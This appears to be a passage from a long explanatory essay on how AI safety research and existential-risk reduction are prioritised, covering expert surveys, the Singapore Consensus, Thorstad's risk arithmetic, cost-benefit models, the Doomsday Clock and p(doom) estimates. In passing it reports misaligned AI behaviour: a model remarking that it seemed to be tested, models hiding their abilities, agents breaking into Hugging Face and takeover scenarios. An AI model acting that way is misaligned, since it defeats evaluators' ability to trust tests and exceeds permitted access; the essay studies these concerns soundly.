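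Interviews make it harder to tell how many people share a view. When FAR AI reports that seven of its 17 interviewees held one, the other ten may have disagreed or never discussed it. The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and variety of opinion, and partly because he could reach them. All took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although many interviewees criticised it.

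A consensus document comes from negotiation. At a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, researchers sorted their priorities into assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling systems after release. The resulting Singapore Consensus didn't rank research directions, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. After a second meeting in May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. The contributors included staff from competing American and Chinese companies, government institutes, universities and campaign groups. The organisers sent them all a draft and revised it several times to find points of broad agreement.

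The new version adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that nobody managed to prevent. Its contributors judged that prevention alone wasn't enough, partly because anyone can download some powerful models and remove their safeguards. The summary covers seven subjects, including biological weapons, loss of control, child sexual abuse material and mental health. It recommends several kinds of research for each but doesn't rank the subjects.

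A process like this is useful for finding projects that rivals can work on together, which the document compares to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. It is much less useful to a funder who can afford two projects out of thirty, because people find it easier to agree to add a priority than to tell a colleague that theirs should be dropped.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also shows why even a perfect ranking of research would be incomplete. Its contributors consider the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature, and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They say existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Yet a new method for these problems would have scored highly on importance in the 2025 survey, because respondents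 had to assume that people would use it.

### Rankings from 2026

A more recent ranking, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers only security. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how difficult each project would be. A project's cost-effectiveness depended on its importance, the effort it would take, and how far people were already dealing with the problem.

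A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, and an online collection of trusted security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two projects made both top tens: sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. The cost-effectiveness list also includes a standard vocabulary, which would be cheap but is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service by itself. Someone with a small budget could reasonably start with the cost-effectiveness list, but a government should look at the importance list first.

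Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and two of them own shares in it. Standards for this kind of testing came second for cost-effectiveness, and the paper says Irregular could profit if people adopted the recommendations. RAND, the research organisation where several other authors work, told the independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for signs of bias. That is a sensible precaution, but it can't show how the list would have looked if people without a stake had designed the process.

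In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted far more people, 272 in all. They used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views in between. But they asked which risks deserve priority, rather than which research does. A funder can't infer research priorities directly from a ranking of risks, because the most serious risk may be one that no current research would reduce.

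The rankings are also not fully independent, because some people contributed to more than one of the documents. Casper, one of the lead writers in Singapore, also co-wrote the Delphi study. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave feedback on the 2025 survey and co-wrote the security paper. Agreement between two of these documents may partly reflect the same people giving the same opinion twice.

### Why the experts disagree

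Much of the disagreement is about what kind of catastrophe to expect. In the FAR AI interviews, seven people accepted some version of a scenario in which a misaligned AI system takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, the gradual loss of human influence or the collapse of institutions. Someone who expects a takeover has good reason to study deception and ways to control a hostile model. That work would help less against a gradual loss of influence, because most people could end up powerless even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. In the comments on his post, Critch said the largest share of his estimate of existential risk came from problems other than individual systems failing to do what their creators or users want. That helps explain his doubts about alignment research.

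People also disagree about who will solve the problem. If AI companies will do most of the work because it is profitable, outside researchers should look for what companies leave undone, as Critch tried to do. Many of Gekker and colleagues' projects need a state, because they think no single company could handle the attacks that companies face from foreign governments. If AI systems will do most of the safety research, as Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines assumes, ways of checking that research become a higher priority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and calls for methods to verify that the overseers are trustworthy.

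Experts also disagree about how much we can learn about more powerful models by studying today's. Seven of the FAR AI interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to existing language models, while four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, recalled that many people had once expected human-level AI to resemble AlphaGo, the system that mastered the board game Go.

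Suppose experiments on current models are worth 3 if later systems resemble them and nothing if they don't, while theory is worth 1 either way. Anyone who puts the chance of resemblance above one in three should prefer experiments. Two of the seven would concentrate on current models regardless of how likely the resemblance is, because nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet. In effect, they value theory done without such a system at much less than 1.

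The evidence so far favours the seven, since the 2026 document from Singapore is still largely about language models and agents built on them. But a later model with the same basic design can still behave differently when people test it. Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6, an Anthropic model, often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. That is a problem for the kind of testing that ranked highest in the 2025 survey, but also a reason to fund the sixth-ranked area, which includes detecting models that hide their abilities.

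Finally, experts who agree about all of this can still rank areas differently because they use different criteria. Critch gave agent foundations 3 out of 10 for helpfulness, but it had the highest scores in his table for educational value and neglect. In the 2025 survey, two closely related subjects came 53rd and 59th, which is unsurprising because the survey asked what $10 million would achieve in two years. A student who wants to learn how to think about the problem could choose agent foundations even though a funder who needs results by 2028 would turn it down.

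## Should preventing extinction come first?

Andrew Critch and the researchers in the FAR AI interviews judged safety work by how much it would reduce existential risk. That is the right test only if reducing existential risk does more good than anything else the same people and money could achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that it does.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is bigger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the war that kills everyone ends a history that might have continued for another billion years.

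Bostrom estimates that if Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, roughly 10¹⁶ people could still live. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. The career models valued a microdoom at 8,000 lives because they counted only people alive now, whereas Bostrom's estimate makes it worth 10 billion. He gets far larger figures if people settle space or if minds can run on computers.

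Bostrom proposes a rule he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims. He also assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a happy life counts equally whether the person already exists or might be born in a million years. Someone who thinks it is no loss if possible people never exist can reject the argument for that reason. The most damaging objection, though, is to Bostrom's arithmetic, and it applies even if everything else in his argument is accepted.

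### Why high risk makes survival worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad sets out the objection in *High risk, low reward*. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, credits the underlying model to Toby Ord, Thomas Adamczewski and Thorstad. It assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that the risk of extinction in each century is the same, r. The expected value of the future is then

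v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for the later ones, which adds up to v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

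(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk cancels out, so a 10% cut gains 0.1v whether it takes the risk from 20% to 18% or from 0.2% to 0.18%. In the more dangerous world, the cut is more likely to prevent a disaster this century, but humanity can then expect a proportionally shorter future. If we compare equal cuts in percentage points instead, safety work is less valuable when the risk is high. A cut of one point gains 0.5v when the risk is 2% but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

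More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century and each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, gains 0.5v. If all centuries are worth the same but people could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every century, they would gain about 0.56v.

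In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to Bostrom's billion years, which is ten million centuries. Humanity has even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long only if the risk per century is below about two in a million. At 20% per century, the chance of lasting just 100 centuries is about two in ten billion. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction of a millionth of a percentage point can therefore deliver his billion years only if later centuries are already almost free of risk.

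The correction can change whether preventing biological catastrophe looks more cost-effective than funding global health charities. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. By one of their methods, this would cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes that total existential risk is 20% per century and that the cut lasts for only one century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100.

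Even so, f × v can be large. If 8 billion people are alive throughout, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 80 billion years. Thorstad disputes the claim that safety work has astronomical value, but he accepts that it may still be valuable. Some of the earlier estimates are also compatible with his objection. At a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life. Rethink Priorities counted only the next 120 to 180 years when it set the threshold for safety work to beat mosquito nets, which is a shorter future than even Thorstad's pessimistic case allows.

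### Is the danger temporary?

The result is very different if the risk falls after this century. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth v plus 999v, or 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which gains 20v. The same cut gained 0.1v when the risk stayed at 20%.

Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis", after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, for the idea that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period. The next table shows how the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% depends on how long that period lasts. The figures for one century are calculated from Thorstad's formula, and the rest are from his paper.

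| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, people who survive this one have about a 1.4% chance of surviving the other 19. Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, they should do almost anything to stay alive until Monday. If it will last all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the days they have.

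So the argument depends on whether the danger will end soon, and how safe people will be afterwards. Thorstad doubts that it will end soon. People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Some hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by cooperating more, but Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a much larger change than cooperation would bring. If a country with 5% of the world's people started to act for everyone, it would multiply the number of people it cared about by only 20. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

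Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. He replies that in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the risk, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

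Thorstad explicitly sets aside another argument, which matters most here, that the danger from AI may be concentrated in the years when AI systems first become able to take over. If people get through those years with systems that share their goals or stay under their control, there is no obvious reason why the same danger should return at full strength every century. A temporary danger is therefore more plausible for AI than for weapons, which people can go on building indefinitely. Such systems might also help to manage other risks, but surviving the arrival of advanced AI wouldn't by itself stop engineered pandemics. And an AI-backed authority strong enough to suppress every other threat could become the permanent dictatorship that people also want to prevent.

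Even a small chance that the danger will end makes a large difference. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it ends after one century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever, should value the 10% cut at about 2.1v, roughly 21 times its value under constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point by quoting Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. This is a good answer to anyone who treats constant high risk as a fact. It doesn't restore Bostrom's conclusion that the tiniest reduction in risk outweighs everything else, because that depends on the value of millions of centuries, and 2.1v is the value of about two.

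The timing of the danger also affects which work is best. Muñoz Morán gives the example of a law that restricts the computing power used for AI, but which a later government overturns after five years. The law covers about a twentieth of the risk if that risk is spread evenly over a century, but most of it if the risk is concentrated in those five years.

### The case from people alive today

A simpler way to avoid arguing about the distant future is to leave it out. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think Bostrom's kind of argument is a poor basis for policy in a democracy. A government that followed it would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and few voters care enough about people who might never exist to accept that.

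Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. They assume that each disaster would kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of less than 9 billion. An American's risk of dying in one of these disasters in the next decade is then about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

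US government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, and removing a tenth of that risk is worth $10,000. Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They also think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to the future. The main exception is spending on things like refuges, which would help civilisation recover but protect few people alive today.

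The 1% figure is less reliable than the method used to produce it. An AI system could take permanent control without killing 5 billion people, and Ord would still count that as an existential catastrophe. But his pandemic figure leaves out pandemics that kill billions but allow humanity to recover.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out what share of a country's income should go to reducing the danger from AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, was struck by the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He derives a formula for the best share of income to spend, s:

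s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by what they consume in one year, which is about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 1.8% of GDP.

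That calculation holds the effectiveness of spending fixed, but in his full model the first dollars spent on safety do the most good. His main case assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, with the risk arising only once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

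Jones then tried 10 million combinations of assumptions, ignoring future generations. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1%, or about $850 per American per year, in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and safety work achieves little. In the main case, for example, spending would no longer be worthwhile if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective.

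Because nobody has measured what share of the removable risk a year's GDP would eliminate, Jones treated every value from 0 to 99% as equally likely. The 65.1% depends on that assumption, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified. His results do show that someone who opposes large spending on safety can't just say that future people don't count, but has to argue that the risk is well below 1% or that the money wouldn't reduce it much.

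These arguments support spending more to prevent catastrophes, but they don't show that preventing extinction should come first. Jones compares safety with ordinary consumption, so his model may justify consuming less to fund AI safety without justifying cuts to cancer research. And if only people alive today count, a disaster that kills 99% of them is almost as bad as one that kills them all, so treating extinction as special requires caring about the future it would destroy.

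### What if humanity survives but the future is poor?

People who care about the long-term future may still do more good by improving it than by preventing extinction. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) approximates the value of the future as the chance that we avoid a near-term catastrophe (Surviving) multiplied by how good the future is if we do (Flourishing).

He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that would be 10% as good as the best one people could achieve. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of that best future. Making the future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% of the best would add as much as guaranteeing survival.

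In essays written with Fin Moorhouse, William MacAskill argues that we should expect to fall far short of a very good future. They think such a future is a narrow target and that people are unlikely to converge on it by themselves. A society could be free of poverty and war and still, for example, get the treatment of conscious AI systems badly wrong. MacAskill adds that people already have a selfish reason to prevent disasters but little selfish reason to improve the distant future. He also argues that a world that only just avoided catastrophe was probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. His suggestions include preventing small groups from concentrating power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it correctable, and deciding carefully who gets to use space.

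The figure of 36 is for solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. If a project could remove 1% of the risk to survival, the same money would have to close only about 0.03% of the gap in flourishing to do as much good. Even that may be hard when nobody knows what the best future looks like. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection, and claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark". His ratio also depends on a moral judgement about how good a peaceful, prosperous future would be. For someone who thinks it would have 90% of the possible value, securing survival adds 18% and perfecting the future adds 8%.

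The calculation also assumes that the future is worth having. Some people think the priority should be to prevent s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A civilisation that spread through space could run vast numbers of digital minds in misery. If a surviving humanity had a 99% chance of creating a future worth 1 and a 1% chance of creating one worth −200, survival would be worth about −1 on average. Preventing extinction would then do harm unless people also reduced the chance of the terrible outcome. Someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight could accept this if they think the worst futures might be far larger in scale than the good ones.

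Nobody can say whether −200 is reasonable, and with −50 instead, survival would be worth about +0.5. That uncertainty is a reason to look for work that makes terrible futures less likely without making extinction more likely. MacAskill says s-risks might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how much anyone can do about them.

People could also lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it, through gradual steps that are each legal and profitable. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need employees and customers. If AI systems did most of the work and fighting, those in power would have less reason to listen to everyone else.

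Preventing a gradual loss of influence competes with preventing extinction, but it can be part of preventing existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it. One of his four kinds of existential risk is a "flawed realization", in which humanity develops advanced technology in a way that is dismal and can't be put right. He considered such outcomes comparable in seriousness to extinction and thought the discussion had focused too heavily on extinction. The cost-benefit arguments above would miss a gradual loss of influence almost entirely, because they are based on the number of deaths. The weakest part of the case for prioritizing it is the claim that the loss would be permanent. Slow change gives people time to notice and object, and the danger is greatest if they notice only after they have lost the power to respond.

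### The case for present harms

Many critics would rather start with the damage AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The best practical argument for putting present harms first is that people can find out whether their work helps. If a hospital's software misjudges the needs of black patients, researchers can measure the error, correct the software and measure again. Nobody can test work on extinction risk this way, so Karnofsky's argument for shrinking poorly supported estimates favours present harms. But that may not be enough to put them first. If everyone faced the 1% risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for Americans, the expected toll would be about 80 million deaths in a decade. Even after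 a heavy discount, catastrophe could still be the larger problem.

The best moral argument for dealing with present harms is that someone who is harming people ought to stop and make amends, even if they could do more good elsewhere. A company whose hiring tool rejects qualified women can't excuse itself by giving money to extinction research. This is a strong reason for companies and regulators to deal with present harms, whatever the risk of extinction turns out to be, but a weaker one for a donor who had no part in the harm and is free to help wherever the money does the most good.

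### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics also claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from these problems and so benefit the companies responsible for them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The fourth group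 read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are, and how large their impact would be. This table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses.

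| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants in the third study rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

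One result does fit the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). The larger third study didn't find this effect. Judging from its P value, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, so any distraction is probably small.

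The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments to argue that different worries about AI usually reinforce each other. The first study gives that view some support, since reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could also cause immediate harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, have the opposite complaint to the critics. They report that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

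These experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. They can't show what years of news coverage do, or how editors, officials and grantmakers respond. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich announcement than in her paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The ratings also don't measure the competition that the critics worry about most. A participant can give both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose what goes in it, and an agency that hires ten more experts on biological weapons may have no money left for investigators of biased lending. Ethics and safety researchers, who seldom cite each other, may compete for grants in the same way. These trade-offs could happen even if officials stayed just as worried about bias. They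 might not happen if alarm about extinction persuaded a government to spend more on AI oversight of every kind, or if one law required companies to report both sorts of incident. To find out, someone would have to follow budgets, bills and hearings for several years and estimate what would have happened to the work on present harms if officials had heard less about extinction.

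## What do the Doomsday Clock, p(doom) and other indicators of urgency measure?

The warnings about extinction that officials and voters hear often come with a number, such as "85 seconds to midnight" or "a 10% chance of doom". The Doomsday Clock's setting is a committee's judgement, and people use "10%" for several different predictions, but a donor could easily mistake either number for a measurement of risk.

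### Who sets the Doomsday Clock?

The Doomsday Clock uses the time left until midnight to represent how close humanity is to destroying itself with technology. Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the magazine introduced the Clock two years later, at seven minutes to midnight. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, chose the time himself until he died in 1973, relying on his conversations with scientists and policy experts around the world.

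The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board has set the Clock since then. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the board has 18 experts in subjects from nuclear science to military history and meets twice a year. Its members consult colleagues and a separate Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates, and announce the time each January.

The experts who set the Doomsday Clock have no formula. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the *Bulletin*'s president, explained that the time doesn't come from feeding data into a computer. According to an interview in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the experts have to set aside "all nuance" and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. Their answer determines which way the hands should move, but not how far.

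On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. This cut the remaining time by 4.5%, but nobody on the board claims that the risk of catastrophe rose by that or any other amount. The board could have chosen 87 or 80 seconds without contradicting any of its evidence.

Comparing settings from different decades is even harder, because the Clock now covers more dangers. Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018) notes that it covered only nuclear weapons until 2007, when the *Bulletin* added climate change. The Clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and again in 2018, when the board was weighing a longer list of dangers. The furthest it has been from midnight is 17 minutes, in 1991. The *Bulletin* has moved the hands 27 times, eight of them away from midnight according to ITWeb (2026), which cites Wikipedia.

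AI was one of several reasons for the Doomsday Clock's latest move. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) begins with nuclear weapons, including three conflicts involving nuclear powers and the approaching end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It then covers record carbon dioxide levels and the danger of "mirror life", artificial cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which could spread through ecosystems without the usual checks on their growth.

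The board treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. It worries that people could use AI to design new pathogens or spread false information. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) adds that AI may become part of the systems that advise commanders on using nuclear weapons, even if a human always makes the final decision. These are serious concerns, but much of the safety field wants to prevent a different one, a takeover by misaligned AI. Nobody can say how many of the four seconds were due to AI. If nuclear tensions had eased while AI became more dangerous, the hands might not have moved at all.

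### A clock for AI alone

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, launched an AI Safety Clock in September 2024, set at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight represents the point at which "uncontrolled AGI" could do significant harm. IMD defines uncontrolled AGI as a highly autonomous system that excels at mental tasks, works without supervision and can act on the physical world.

According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the staff choose the time by combining their own research and experts' opinions with software that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. They consider how well AI systems reason (sophistication), how far they act without people (autonomy) and how much they can affect the world (execution). They also consider laws and companies' safety policies, which could in principle move the hands back.

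IMD moved its clock to 20 minutes to midnight in September 2025, citing the spread of AI agents and military uses of AI (IMD, 2025). In March 2026, it announced a move to 18 minutes (IMD, 2026). The clock was still there in early September, nearly two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Because IMD resets the clock only every few months, it can't give prompt warning of new dangers.

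IMD contrasts its "more rigorous approach" with the speculation behind most predictions about AGI. It follows thousands of sources, which is more systematic than asking one famous person for a number. But the software is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how a new model or law changes the clock's time, and the inputs include the opinions of famous experts. IMD also says that it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AGI, which is sensible because taking the minutes literally leads to absurd results. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months. At that speed, it would reach midnight in about August 2028, but nobody at IMD has made that forecast.

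The two clocks can't be compared either. The Doomsday Clock is about 13 times closer to midnight than IMD's clock, even though midnight means the apocalypse on the Doomsday Clock and only significant harm on IMD's.

### What does a p(doom) of 10% mean?

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It has a clear unit, but its meaning also depends on which catastrophe the person has in mind, by what date, and what they assume people will do in the meantime, and these details easily get lost.

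In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortened the period to "this decade", which cut about six of the ten years. IMD attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, assuming no strict regulation. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also gives Hinton's figure as 10%, but "potentially within a decade" and without the assumption about regulation. Hinton may have changed his mind, but the 10% figure alone doesn't show whether he did.

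A p(doom) estimate depends heavily on its end date. A constant 10% risk per decade adds up to about 27% over 30 years (1 − 0.9³). The estimate also depends on assumptions about what people will do. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, for example, more than halves if governments reach a strong international agreement.

The outcome being forecast can also be far milder than "doom" implies. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated the chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster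 (someone with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions) said 70%.

In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts on AI risk, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The groups and questions were different in 2026, but the superforecasters were no longer the less worried group. One possible explanation is that they expect AI to cause disasters but doubt that any disaster would kill everyone.

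| Whose estimate | Outcome | By when | Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | None | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, in IMD's version | Extinction | Within 30 years | No strict regulation | 10% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative's experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years | No further safeguards | 10% |
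| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Experts on the 2026 panel | An event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None | 62% |

Superforecasters' track records are only limited evidence that 0.38% is the better estimate. They built those records on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

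### Wording and who answers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

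One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause that outcome, and the median answer was 5%. Another added a limit of 100 years, and the median was still 5%. A third asked only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Spelling out a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

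The choice of average also matters. For the version of the question with no date, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the mean as 5%.

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median answer to the version of the question with no date doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, which makes the median jump. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and everyone else says 5% or less, the median is at most 5%. If two more respondents in every hundred switch to 10%, the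 median becomes 10%. The mean is therefore the better guide to the change, and it suggests that researchers became slightly more worried.

Wording affects the surveys' timelines even more. In December 2024, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098.

About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the fourth round replied. Across the three versions, 51% of 1,489 people, or about 760, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Those 760 people equal 4% of the 19,874 addresses that received an invitation. The survey reflects the views of the other researchers only if the respondents are typical of them. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the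 conferences where it looked for people to survey.

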